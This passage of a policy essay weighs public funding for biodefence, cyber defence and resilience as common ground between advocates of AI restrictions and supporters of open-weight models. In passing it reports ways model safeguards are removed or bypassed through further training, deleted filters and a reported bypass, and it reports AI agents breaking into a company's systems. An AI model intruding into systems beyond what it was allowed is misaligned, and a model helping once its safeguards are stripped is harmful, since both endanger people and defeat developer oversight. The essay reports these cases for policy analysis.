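# Public funding of defensive technologies as common ground between supporters of AI restrictions and open-source advocates

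## What counts as defence, and who are the two camps?

Governments can reduce the harm that people do with artificial intelligence (AI) by limiting what companies may build or release. They can also strengthen the defences of likely targets, such as software, hospitals and the firms that sell synthetic DNA. People in AI policy have disagreed about limits since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and one of the sharpest disputes is over models that anyone can download. They disagree much less about defence. Many who want tight limits and many who want free release agree that society should be harder to attack, so public funding for defensive technology looks like something both could support. Whether they agree in practice depends on what each side means by defence and what it expects defence to replace.

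### Models that anyone can download

An AI model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that a developer adjusts in training until the model gives useful answers. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can monitor what customers ask, block abusers and fix a fault for everyone at once. A company that publishes the weights gives up these controls, and anyone can download, run and modify the resulting open-weight model. People often loosely call such models open source. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 100 experts, notes that most developers publish the weights without the training code or data, and that Meta attaches restrictive licence terms to its Llama models.

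Training a leading AI model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A hospital or university that can't afford this can adapt an open model, for medical notes or for a language that large companies neglect, and keep its data on its own machines. Outside researchers can also examine the model for faults.

A developer can't recall a published model, though. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take it down, which stops casual users, but anyone who already has a copy can run it or post it elsewhere. If the developer later finds a dangerous flaw and issues a corrected version, nobody has to install it.

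Users can remove the safeguards for a related reason. A model refuses to help with a nerve agent because its developer trained it to refuse, and the effect of that training is stored in the weights the user downloads. The user can train the model further on harmful examples until it stops refusing, or delete the filtering code around it, without the developer seeing. Developers do have countermeasures. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which removing harmful material from the training data resisted such retraining ten times better than protections added afterwards, though it may weaken useful abilities. OpenAI retrained its own open-weight models to misbehave and reported that they stayed below its threshold for high capability. It is still hard to measure how well any of these protections would withstand a determined attacker.

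People usually judge the release of an open model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. This comparison is fair because closed models are not safe either. Users trick them into ignoring their safeguards, and thieves could steal their weights. But if each release adds a small, acceptable amount of risk and then becomes part of the baseline for the next, the total risk can grow a lot without any single release looking like the problem.

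### Two ranges of opinion

"Camps" is a convenient word for what are really two spreads of opinion, and they touch in the middle.

Restrictionists want binding limits on developing, releasing or accessing the most capable AI. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, is at the mild end. He wrote in July 2026 that the company has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, but he wants mandatory testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The tests would cover cyberattack, biological weapons and alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended). Employees of the leading laboratories went a step further in a statement described by Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, but not yet to slow it.

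Others want a prohibition. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for banning AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. The statement had 71,390 signatures by July 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon among the early signatories, so the supporters don't all share the same politics.

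At the far end of the restriction camp, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-R1, trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, already exceeds the upper limit. Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last decades.

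These people fear different things, which matters for any deal over defence. Scher and colleagues worry mainly about AI that nobody controls. Amodei worries most about authoritarian governments with superior AI, and after that about misuse and misalignment. Better-defended hospitals help with misuse but do much less about the other dangers.

Open-source advocates want capable models to remain downloadable and oppose limits aimed at open release. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July, sets out their moderate position. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed when Microsoft closed it. The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Their objection to "premature restrictions" leaves room for later ones, and they accept protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms".

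Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), writing for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, leave less room for restrictions, and one of their sections is titled "Ban the bans". They want the law to punish anyone who uses a model to hurt people, but not to restrict model development or hold open developers liable when others misuse their work. They also object to rules that open developers cannot obey, such as a duty to revoke a licence that is irrevocable by definition, because they consider such rules disguised bans.

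The two camps overlap. Amodei agreed with much of the July letter, and OpenAI signed it two days after Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) placed the company alongside Anthropic on the other side of the argument. Both camps also include companies with commercial interests in the outcome. Closed-model companies stand to gain from scrutiny of open rivals, which is why critics such as the Trump administration adviser David Sacks warn of regulatory capture, meaning safety rules that entrench the largest firms. Supporters of open models can face the same suspicion, because the letter's signatories include chipmakers and cloud companies, which earn more when more businesses run their own models.

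### What makes a technology defensive

Here, a defensive technology is one that lowers the chance of an attack or the damage it does, no matter who holds the AI model. A practical test is to imagine that the attacker has the model's weights on a private machine and has removed every safeguard. A DNA supplier's checks on its orders count as defence because they would be as useful as before, whereas the model's refusals would be worthless.

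Four families pass the test:

- **Biodefence.** Synthesis screening means that companies selling synthetic DNA check each order, and the customer placing it, for signs of danger.
- **Cyber defence.** Security teams find and repair software flaws before attackers use them. Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for unknown flaws, reportedly foiled attempts to exploit one in 2025.
- **Media provenance.** A camera or editing program attaches a verifiable record of where a picture came from and how anyone has altered it.
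- **General resilience.** Backup power keeps a hospital running whether the cause of the blackout is a cyberattack or a storm.

Watermarks, the hidden signals that let software recognise AI output, are closer to a limit on a model than a defence against it, because they work only if whoever runs the model leaves them on.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) draws this distinction most carefully. It breaks the route to harm into five steps: somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and then a wider impact. Capability-modifying interventions, such as training a model to refuse or releasing it only to selected users, act on development and spread. Adaptation reduces the resulting harm without changing which capabilities exist or who has them. Climate policy has the same division, between cutting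 emissions and building flood defences.

Adaptation can avoid harm, defend against it or remedy it. The running example is spear phishing, which means sending deceptive emails tailored to particular people. In this example, a criminal uses an AI system to write such emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer.

To *avoid* the attack, the company makes its employees' names and contact details hard to find, and the state makes punishment likely enough to deter criminals. To *defend* against the emails once they arrive, the company trains staff to spot them, installs warning tools and lets only a few people open sensitive files, with a colleague's approval. To *remedy* a break-in, it relies on false documents it has already planted on its servers, so that a foreign buyer cannot tell which designs are real. None of these measures requires knowing which model wrote the emails.

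One reason not to focus only on the models is that the cost of matching a given level of capability keeps falling. Training GPT-3 took at least an estimated $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3. A rule fixed to one level of capability therefore applies to smaller and smaller developers, and eventually perhaps to private individuals. Limits on models also affect legitimate users, since removing virology to stop terrorists also takes it away from students and vaccine researchers.

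*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a companion essay by one of the paper's authors, uses road safety as an encouraging example. Road deaths began to fall around 1970, even as the number of vehicles kept rising, thanks to seat belts, crumple zones, speed enforcement and a change in attitudes to drink-driving. The precedent is a good one, but it is awkward because cars had by then been on the roads for most of a century, and Bernardi and colleagues warn that AI may raise problems faster than society can put solutions in place.

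### Resilience and the evidence for it

Bengio and colleagues group the same kinds of measures by what they do about a shock. Measures that *resist* make the shock less likely or less severe, and those that *absorb* keep vital functions going while it lasts. Measures that *recover* restore normal service afterwards, and those that *adapt* change the system so that the next shock does less damage. "Adapt" is narrower here than Bernardi's "adaptation", which covers all four. Their examples fit the four groups roughly as follows.

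| Family | Resist | Absorb | Recover | Adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biodefence | Screening DNA orders | Early detection, quarantine | Stockpiled vaccines and antibiotics | Stronger international biosecurity rules |
| Cyber defence | Finding and patching flaws | Isolating infected systems | Restoring from offline backups | Incident reports that change practice |
| Media | Disclosure of synthetic content | Real-time detection and labelling | Corrections for people who saw a fake | Liability for undisclosed fakes |
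| General resilience | Outside audits, simulations | Humans able to take over from a failed AI system | Incident response plans | Insurance, new standards |

Nobody knows whether most of these defences work against AI-enabled attacks. Bengio and colleagues call current efforts "uneven and largely untested", and they drew the examples from precedents that did not involve AI. They rate cyber incident response as relatively mature and the detection of AI-made content as nascent.

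The gap matters more for some measures than for others. An offline backup restores a hospital's records whether a person or an AI wrote the malware. A fake-video detector has to keep pace with the programs that make the videos, so a buyer can't learn much from last year's good result.

### Tools that help both sides

Some defensive tools, such as software that finds security flaws, are also useful to attackers. Much of the disagreement over open weights is about the offence-defence balance, which is whether a given advance helps attackers or defenders more. The signatories of the Microsoft letter hold that defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use, and that openness lets more teams find and fix flaws. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely. He gives the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly while a defence takes years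 to deploy.

Both could be right, since they are mostly discussing different fields. Bengio and colleagues cite one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. In computer security, the outcome may depend on who gets the capability first. If defenders get the best models before equivalent ones spread, they can patch their systems before attackers exploit them. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time before equivalent models spread an adaptation buffer.

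This is a practical problem for public funders, because a grant for an AI system that searches for software flaws, unlike one for hospital generators, might end up helping an attacker.

### Why the market buys too little, and what defence is for

Suppose a DNA supplier screens every order. It pays for the staff and software, and it may lose impatient customers to a competitor that does not screen. If the screening stops a pandemic, everyone on Earth benefits, though almost none of them paid for it. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good because nobody can be excluded from it and one person's share does not reduce another's. Each firm has a reason to leave the expense to others, so together they spend less than the protection is worth. AI developers are in a similar position because they bear only part of the harm their models cause.

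The case for government money is stronger for some defences than for others. A bank that buys offline backups keeps most of the benefit, so it needs little encouragement. Software that thousands of companies use but none owns is a better candidate for public funding. For instance, the US defence research agency DARPA funds work on translating old code from the programming language C into Rust, which rules out a common class of security flaw.

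Governments could instead make somebody else pay, through liability or compulsory insurance. But Ramaswamy and Perault reject liability for open developers whose models other people misuse. If those developers are not liable and the culprit cannot pay, victims or taxpayers bear the cost. Opposition to limits on release therefore adds to the case for public funding of defence. That case shows that markets will spend too little, but not whether a particular programme would work.

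Defence and restrictions are complements if each makes the other more valuable. Delaying a model's release by six months is worth more if engineers spend that time patching, and the patching is worth more if they have time to finish it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reasoned this way after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), he said it might be necessary to pace AI development to leave "enough time for society to harden".

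Defensive technologies and AI restrictions are substitutes if each makes the other less necessary. For example, if synthesis screening caught every dangerous order, there would be less reason to keep virology out of AI models.

Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to limits on capability. They argue that without adaptation, the main way to avoid unacceptable harm from open models is to restrict openness. They also argue that adaptation offers a better chance of keeping the benefits while reducing the harms. Restrictionists can use the paper to support combining adaptation with limits, while open-source advocates can use it to support dropping the limits once the defences are in place.

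## Do both camps support public money for defence?

It is easy to agree that society should be harder to attack. Naming a programme that would help takes more commitment, and lobbying for its budget takes even more, because an organisation can press a government on only a few things at once. A general argument for adaptation that either camp can quote, like the one Bernardi and colleagues make, shows only the easiest kind of agreement, so the two camps' requests to governments are better evidence.

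### d/acc

The most deliberate attempt at a shared programme is d/acc, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, wants to speed up technology in general, and defensive technology most of all. The programme covers physical, biological, computer and information defence. Its projects include cleaner indoor air, vaccines with openly published recipes, mathematical proofs that software does what its designers intended, and Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X attach corrections to misleading posts.

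A technology must help defenders more than attackers, without handing more power to a central authority. Buterin illustrates both requirements with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Scientists identify the genetic sequence of a new virus, and a day later people can download an update that lets a pocket air tester detect it. People wear a mask if the tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive, while air filters in buildings have already slowed the spread. About 60% of people follow this advice, which is enough to end the outbreak within two months without a lockdown or mandate.

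Buterin combines the two tests because he thinks free societies do best where defence is easy. Where attack is easy, people either live with a constant risk of catastrophe or accept a protector who stays in charge permanently. He also thinks central authorities make serious mistakes, such as the World Health Organization taking years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air.

Buterin's programme might appeal to both camps. He favours publishing and distrusts gatekeepers, as open-source advocates do, and restrictionists get an ally in the technology industry who takes catastrophe seriously. But the criticism he found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They expect AI to match humans in about three years and to far exceed them three years after that. They argue that nobody can finish the defences in that time, so governments must also slow the dangerous work. Buterin's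 answer includes some fallback restrictions, which he regards as temporary.

Most of the people who have joined so far are builders. In autumn 2024 Devcon, Ethereum's developer conference, held a full day of d/acc talks, with speakers on all four kinds of defence and on neurotechnology. Buterin was pleased that people from unrelated fields took a real interest in each other's work, and he calls for more "broad coalition building". But the coalition he describes connects vaccine researchers with cryptographers, and he doesn't claim to have united supporters and opponents of limits on AI. He sees cryptocurrency communities as the natural early users.

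Buterin accepts that many defensive technology projects can't support themselves through sales, since a developer who gives up control of a product also gives up most of the usual ways to charge for it. But he doesn't ask any government for a budget. He takes seriously the complaint that governments have used public goods to justify central planning, so he prefers funding methods in which no official chooses which projects get money.

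One of these is quadratic funding, which uses a pool of money to top up small donations. If donors give a project the amounts c₁, c₂ and so on, the project receives

(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

with the pool paying the difference. A hundred people who give $1 each produce a total of $10,000, because the square roots add up to 100. One person who gives $100 produces only $100, with nothing added. (Organisers scale the top-up down when the pool is too small.) The formula rewards breadth of support, which is a reasonable sign that something is a public good.

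Buterin concedes that quadratic funding can also become a popularity contest, in which apps people see every day get more money than the obscure software those apps depend on. His newer proposal, deep funding, asks jurors narrower questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third and by how much. People answer narrow questions better than broad ones. In one study, people offered about $80 to save birds whether there were 2,000 or 200,000 of them. Each juror in deep funding answers a small random sample of the comparisons. Competing AI models estimate the rest, and the system combines the models in the proportions that best match the jurors' answers.

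These methods probably suit open-source software better than a vaccine stockpile, which needs one buyer with a lot of money and a reason to keep buying in years without an outbreak. A government could pay into the pool, but Buterin doesn't propose that. He also suggests making companies liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. This would give them a strong reason to pay for their own security, without using taxpayers' money.

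### Ten thousand comments

In early 2025, the Trump administration invited anyone to suggest policies for its forthcoming AI Action Plan, and in April the White House (2025) published more than 10,000 replies. These replies make it easier to judge whether either camp wants public money for defence.

*What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), an analysis by the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), counted 10,068 submissions, most of which don't help show whether both camps support public money for defence. Individuals sent 9,313 of them. About 95% of the individual submissions related to copyright, and over 90% were extremely short, negative and without substance. IFP concentrated on 721 submissions from organisations, used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from them, and tagged each recommendation with one or more of 20 topics.

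Infrastructure, such as data centres and power lines, drew 1,129 recommendations. Security drew 721, or about 15% of the total (the number of organisations was also 721, by coincidence). Open source drew 156, or about 3%. *National AI Action plan should expand open-source offerings, respondents say* (Washington Technology, 2025) described a "multitude" of respondents praising open-source AI, so a reader might expect a higher number.

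Much of what IFP files under security concerns the AI companies themselves, so its count of 721 security recommendations does not by itself show strong demand for defence. The themes include protecting model weights from theft, setting security standards for laboratories and requiring developers to have experts attack their own systems. Only one theme, using AI to find and repair flaws in critical infrastructure, clearly fits the meaning of defence used here. IFP's overview has no heading for biodefence.

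The counts are also limited because they measure recommendations, not organisations, so one group that makes many recommendations can weigh as much as a dozen that make few. They don't separate requests for money from requests for rules, and they don't include the amounts requested. Even the open-source category mixes the camps, because it includes both proposals to fund open models and proposals to evaluate their risks.

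### What particular organisations asked for

On the open-source side, Hugging Face (2025) asked for a good deal of public money in its submission. It wanted the government to expand the National AI Research Resource, a pilot scheme that gives researchers computing power and data, and to reserve some public computing for open-source projects. It also wanted investment in open datasets and in models that use less energy. On security, it recommended documenting AI systems better and applying ordinary cybersecurity practice to them.

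Mozilla (2025), which makes the Firefox browser, also backed the research resource and opposed export controls on open-source AI. But it told the administration that "well-designed regulation is needed", according to MLex's *Mozilla calls for strong federal AI rules, open-source investment* (2025). In *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) gave the view of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Besides its usual preference for rules on harmful use, the firm wanted a National AI Competitiveness Institute that would supply start-ups and researchers with computing power, data and evaluation tools.

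Other supporters of open models had similar priorities. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* reports that Meta spent most of its submission arguing for open source and warned that export controls on open source would let Chinese companies set the standard. The research institute Ai2 (2025) put funding for an open ecosystem first. The AI Alliance wanted the government to prioritize open-source models in its own work.

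The best-known advocates of restriction didn't ask for defence money either. *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (Van Beek, 2025), written for the Future of Life Institute, asks for a moratorium on systems that might escape human control, compulsory off-switches, and export controls on the most dangerous models, with no exception for open source. It also asks for a ban on AI that is superhumanly good at persuasion. It mentions cyberattacks and biological weapons, but as criteria for deciding which models to control.

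Anthropic (2025) asked for government testing of powerful models, more money to enforce export controls on chips, and better protection of AI laboratories against theft. It had found that DeepSeek's R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the person asking was plainly malicious. It didn't think R1 was capable enough to be a real danger, but a more capable successor might be. Anthropic used this finding to argue that the government should be able to evaluate new models quickly, which would give officials a warning but no way to recall the model. The same finding also looks like a good reason to strengthen biodefence.

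Two less famous organisations did ask for public money for defence. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group that also favours export controls and safeguards against weapons of mass destruction, said the government should "invest aggressively" in finding and fixing weaknesses that the next generation of AI cyberattacks could exploit. The group also wanted the standards agency NIST to fund research into detecting deepfakes and authenticating genuine media. In *Response to AI Action Plan Request for Comment*, written for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, Hopkins, Cicero and Inglesby (2025) asked for investment in the data and computing that researchers need to predict viral mutations, spot outbreaks early and develop treatments.

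The table records who asked for public money for each kind of defence.

| Submission | Biodefence | Cyber defence | Provenance | Main requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | No | No | No | Public computing, open data, efficient models |
| Mozilla | No | No | No | Public AI infrastructure, support for open source |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues, Andreessen Horowitz | No | No | No | Rules on harmful use, a competitiveness institute |
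| Anthropic | No | No | No | Model testing, export enforcement, laboratory security |
| Van Beek, Future of Life Institute | No | No | No | Moratorium, off-switches, export controls |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Rules only | Yes | Yes | Model testing, infrastructure defence, export controls |
| Hopkins and colleagues, Johns Hopkins | Yes | No | No | Biological testing of models, data and computing |

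The entries for Mozilla and Andreessen Horowitz are based on the summaries each published, which may omit smaller requests. "Rules only" means that Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted the government to keep and strengthen its synthesis screening framework but didn't ask for biodefence spending.

### How much the silence means

Five of the seven, including the two best-known advocates of restriction and all three supporters of open models, left out all three kinds of defence. These omissions weaken the claim that both camps want public money for defence.

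The consultation may have discouraged such requests. NITRD, the federal research office that ran it, asked for ways to sustain American "AI dominance" and avoid burdensome requirements. Respondents evidently adjusted their submissions to suit. Platformer found the word "safety" once in the submissions from OpenAI and Google and not at all in Meta's. But reluctance to offend can't explain everything, since Van Beek asked the same administration for a moratorium, a much harder request to make than protecting power stations from foreign hackers.

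The submissions also date from March 2025, before the most serious AI security incidents, so an organisation that left out cyber defence then may see it differently now. Hugging Face has particular reason to, since OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. The open-weights letter from the same month also emphasises defence much more than the submissions did.

Open-source advocates could also object that the table's definitions exclude their contribution. If open models help defenders, public money for open models is already money for defence. Hugging Face argues that critical infrastructure benefits from models that operators can inspect and run on machines not connected to the internet. R Street, a free-market think tank, told a later federal consultation that open-source AI could become "a pillar of our national security" if the government secured and supported it.

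A grant for a general-purpose model may help defenders, since a hospital's security team may well need a model it can run privately. But the grant doesn't ensure that anyone repairs the hospital's software, so it makes more sense to count it as defence when it also pays for the repairs.

Some defence needs little public money. Hopkins and colleagues wanted the administration to confirm that the synthesis screening framework was still in force. The framework told federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. Suppliers didn't know whether it still applied after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. A clear statement would have cost the government almost nothing. A rule like this is compatible with Andreessen Horowitz's principle of regulating harmful conduct rather than model development, because screening applies to DNA suppliers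 and places no duty on anyone who publishes a model. So the two camps might find it easier to agree on some defensive rules than on public funding for defence.

### From a request to a budget

Even the organisations that named defensive programmes did not say how much they should cost. Americans for Responsible Innovation gave no figure for the aggressive investment in cyber defence it proposed, and Hopkins and colleagues gave none for biosecurity data. Anthropic did give figures for its own priorities. It proposed 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027, and it wanted the government to lower the limit of 1,700 advanced chips that certain countries could order without a licence. People tend to work out figures for what they most want, so the missing ones may mean that defensive programmes were a lower priority.

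The bills that these organisations supported do not fund defence either. Americans for Responsible Innovation backed one bill against publishing sexual deepfakes, another that would let victims sue, and a third that would extend export controls to cloud computing. All three create legal powers or penalties. Hopkins and colleagues did cite one bill that would provide money, the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would authorise between $500,000 and $1.25 million a year for the AI Safety Institute, the government's model-testing body. That money would pay for testing models rather than defending people against them.

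The reason may be the same one that leads markets to underspend on defence. A company that wins cheaper electricity or looser export rules keeps most of the benefit, so it can justify hiring lobbyists, while a group that wins better outbreak detection shares the benefit with everyone. Security firms and vaccine makers profit from defence spending and so have reason to lobby for it, but their interest in contracts is weak evidence of whether the two AI camps agree.

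A few organisations combine the two causes. In its own submission, IFP called for American leadership in open-source AI and for ambitious research programmes on AI reliability and security. IFP could plausibly broker between the two camps, although securing AI systems is only part of making society harder to attack.

Public computing for researchers has the broadest support of any budget item in these submissions. Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Johns Hopkins group all wanted the National AI Research Resource to continue and grow, and Andreessen Horowitz proposed an institute that would do much the same job. The Johns Hopkins group endorsed the CREATE AI Act, which would fully establish the resource, partly because small research groups can't afford the computing that AI work on biosecurity requires. An open-source developer and a biodefence researcher could both lobby for that bill without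 giving anything up.

Although the resource is the most popular item on the list, the two camps would still have to agree on what it should publish, and they already disagree about release. Hugging Face wants the government to invest in open, high-quality datasets. Hopkins and colleagues also want better biological data, but they warn that some datasets could help people design new pathogens or make existing ones more virulent.

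## Do open-source advocates want defence instead of limits on release?

Some of the best-known supporters of open models want defence instead of limits on release. They think governments should stop trying to keep capable AI from the wrong people and put the effort into resilience.

The fullest version of this argument comes from the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predicted that AI would change society over decades, as electricity did. They urged policymakers to reject "nonproliferation", their word for any policy that limits how many people can obtain powerful AI. They extended the argument in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, replying to the journalist Derek Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). Thompson thinks AI is dangerous enough to justify extraordinary regulation, including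 bans on selling some products.

### The case against relying on limits

Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument on how quickly capabilities spread. AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, the hard-to-make material that inspectors can guard to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Many organisations publish their code, data and training methods, and a government can easily afford to train a leading model. Open-weight models are already only months behind the best closed ones, so a limit in one country delays the spread by a few months at most. Lambert (2026), in *6 months to live for open models*, adds that if China did not ban the same models, an American ban would barely inconvenience criminals, who could still get them. Some security agencies may have reached a similar view. In June 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries,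 warned that AI was speeding up attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this to mean that the agencies no longer expect to confine offensive capability to benign users.

Limits on release also burden people who have done nothing wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor call an intervention more "extraordinary" the more it rests on predicted harm, restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypasses ordinary lawmaking. In one of their examples, the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The restrictions are a good example of a harmful mistake, though such mistakes are easier to recognise 30 years later than when officials are making the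 decision.

Relying on one barrier is also dangerous. If safety depends on keeping a model away from attackers, a single theft or a cheaper training method can defeat the policy everywhere at once. The barrier may be weak even while the developer is guarding it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company at first gave it only to selected organisations. According to Lambert, members of a Discord chat group gained access anyway.

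Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop attacks at later steps. Someone planning a phishing attack might ask a model to summarise social media profiles and then to write a persuasive email. Each request looks ordinary, and the model has no information that would show whether the user works in marketing or fraud. A mail filter or browser has a better chance of stopping the attack because it operates where the attack happens. A would-be bioterrorist needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can make each of these harder to acquire without restricting the model.

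Most of these arguments are objections to limits on release. Only the point about later steps concerns defence, and it shows that defenders have places to intervene but not that they will succeed. The conclusion that defence should *replace* limits also depends on these defences working well enough and on someone paying for them.

Narayanan and Kapoor's idea of defence also covers more than hospitals and mail filters. They sort resilience policies into four groups. Three of these, which include early warning systems, research on risks and protection for whistleblowers, should help however AI develops, and Narayanan and Kapoor hope people with very different fears can agree on them. The fourth group includes releasing open models. They admit that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and recommend pursuing it "cautiously" while staying ready to change course. A supporter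 of restrictions could therefore accept most of the programme but reject the release of open models.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor concede

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that nonproliferation measures, with limited exceptions, reduce resilience and make AI more dangerous in the long run. The 2026 essay is more open to short delays. It accepts that government testing before release, if done well, could give defenders more time to prepare, and that restricting access to the most advanced systems "might be helpful in the short run". Narayanan and Kapoor also describe export controls on chips as a modest intervention about which reasonable people can disagree.

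Open-source advocates' acceptance of short delays is a significant change, because a delay that gives defenders time complements defence. They still reject lasting attempts to keep capabilities scarce, which they expect to need ever more intrusive enforcement as training gets cheaper. They could therefore agree on short delays with some supporters of restrictions, but not with those who want a halt of decades.

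Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that official efforts on resilience are "underwhelming", and they have a plausible explanation. Resilience requires Congress to pass laws and provide money, agencies to cooperate, and many schools, hospitals and utilities to change what they do, while a limit on release can come from one presidential order aimed at a handful of companies. It is also satisfying to make the companies that created the risk bear the burden. They therefore expect governments either to invest heavily in resilience or to be "forced to take extraordinary actions" that are more onerous and less effective.

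### Does restriction take money from defence?

Others blame the restrictions themselves for the neglect. *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, which the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, published on 29 June 2026, argues that a focus on keeping models from bad actors "may divert political and financial resources" from patching and better infrastructure. On 12 June, the White House had put export controls on Mythos and its public version, Fable 5, after Amazon reported a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic withdrew both products because the rule was so hard to comply with.

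If restricting models took money from defence, open-source advocates would have a strong reason to oppose even temporary limits. But the only budget figure in the Stimson essay is a proposed $700 million cut to the 2027 budget of CISA, the agency that helps protect American infrastructure from cyberattack. The proposal is good evidence that the administration wanted to spend less on defence, but not that the money went to restricting models. Export orders also cost the Treasury little, since most of the expense falls on the company that loses customers. Evidence of diversion would be, for example, a patching programme shrinking while a licensing office grew, or security staff moving to review models.

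The same administration pursued both policies at once. Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, describes an executive order of 2 June that set up voluntary government review of powerful models before release. The order also directed CISA to help local authorities and infrastructure operators get security tools, and created a clearinghouse for software flaws. This is evidence that officials did not have to choose between the two policies, though it doesn't prove that defence received enough money.

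A shortage of political attention is more plausible. On 23 July members of the House introduced two bills that would let the government restrict, slow or shut down dangerous models. Legislators who spend the summer on those bills have less time for hospital security, though they might not have spent that time on it anyway.

### Marginal risk depends on defence

Many advocates of release make a more basic point, which is that an open model may add little danger to begin with. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out the standard way to check. An analyst should answer six questions about any proposed misuse:

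1. What is the threat, and who would carry it out?
2. How great is the risk without open models?
3. What defences exist already?
4. What evidence is there that open models add to the risk?
5. How easily could new or improved defences deal with the addition?
6. What is uncertain, and what does the analysis assume?

When they applied the questions to seven earlier studies, they found six incomplete. Those six had not shown that open models add risk, which does not mean that open models add none. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a 2026 paper on safeguards, still describes the added risk compared with closed models as unclear.

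Kapoor and colleagues worked through two examples. They judged the marginal risk low for software that finds security flaws, because attackers had used automated tools for years and defenders could use AI too, with better access to their own systems. The marginal risk seemed considerable to them for sexual images made without the subject's consent. People had adapted open image models to depict particular individuals, the models could run on a phone, and good defences looked hard to build. It was also too late to recall the models. Kapoor and colleagues thought the authorities could still act against the distribution of versions specially adapted for making such images, which is a narrow limit on release.

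In reaching their low estimate for security flaws, Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Marginal risk therefore depends partly on the defender. If a hospital cancels its security budget, the marginal risk of the next open model goes up even though the model is the same. An advocate who cites the low estimate to support release is relying on someone to keep paying for defence.

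Small increases in risk can also add up faster than expected. If a regulator permits any release that raises the existing risk by no more than 10%, eight releases at that limit would all pass but together more than double the risk (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14). The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to the frog that does not notice the water heating, and recommends fixing a tolerable level of risk before making the comparisons. That solves the problem but is much stricter, because if the regulator allows only 10% above the original level, the first release can use up the whole allowance.

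One open-weight developer has accepted the point about accumulation and made defence part of the decision to release. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* for the safety organisation Concordia AI and for Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models. They ask developers to consider what a model can do after someone strips its safeguards, who might misuse it, and where people will run it. In their framework, these factors determine how much danger the release creates, and a developer should hold the model back if that is more than the country's societal resilience can absorb. A model might therefore be acceptable in a country where every DNA supplier screens its orders but not in one where none does. Z.AI let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 first and published the weights after further checks.

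This treats defence as a condition of release, which is closer to what restrictionists want than anything in Narayanan and Kapoor. It is also rather vague. Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" but supply no measure of resilience, so a developer eager to publish could always judge society ready. Published models also spread across borders, so the resilience that matters may be that of the worst-defended country, which had no say in the release.

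### The July letter

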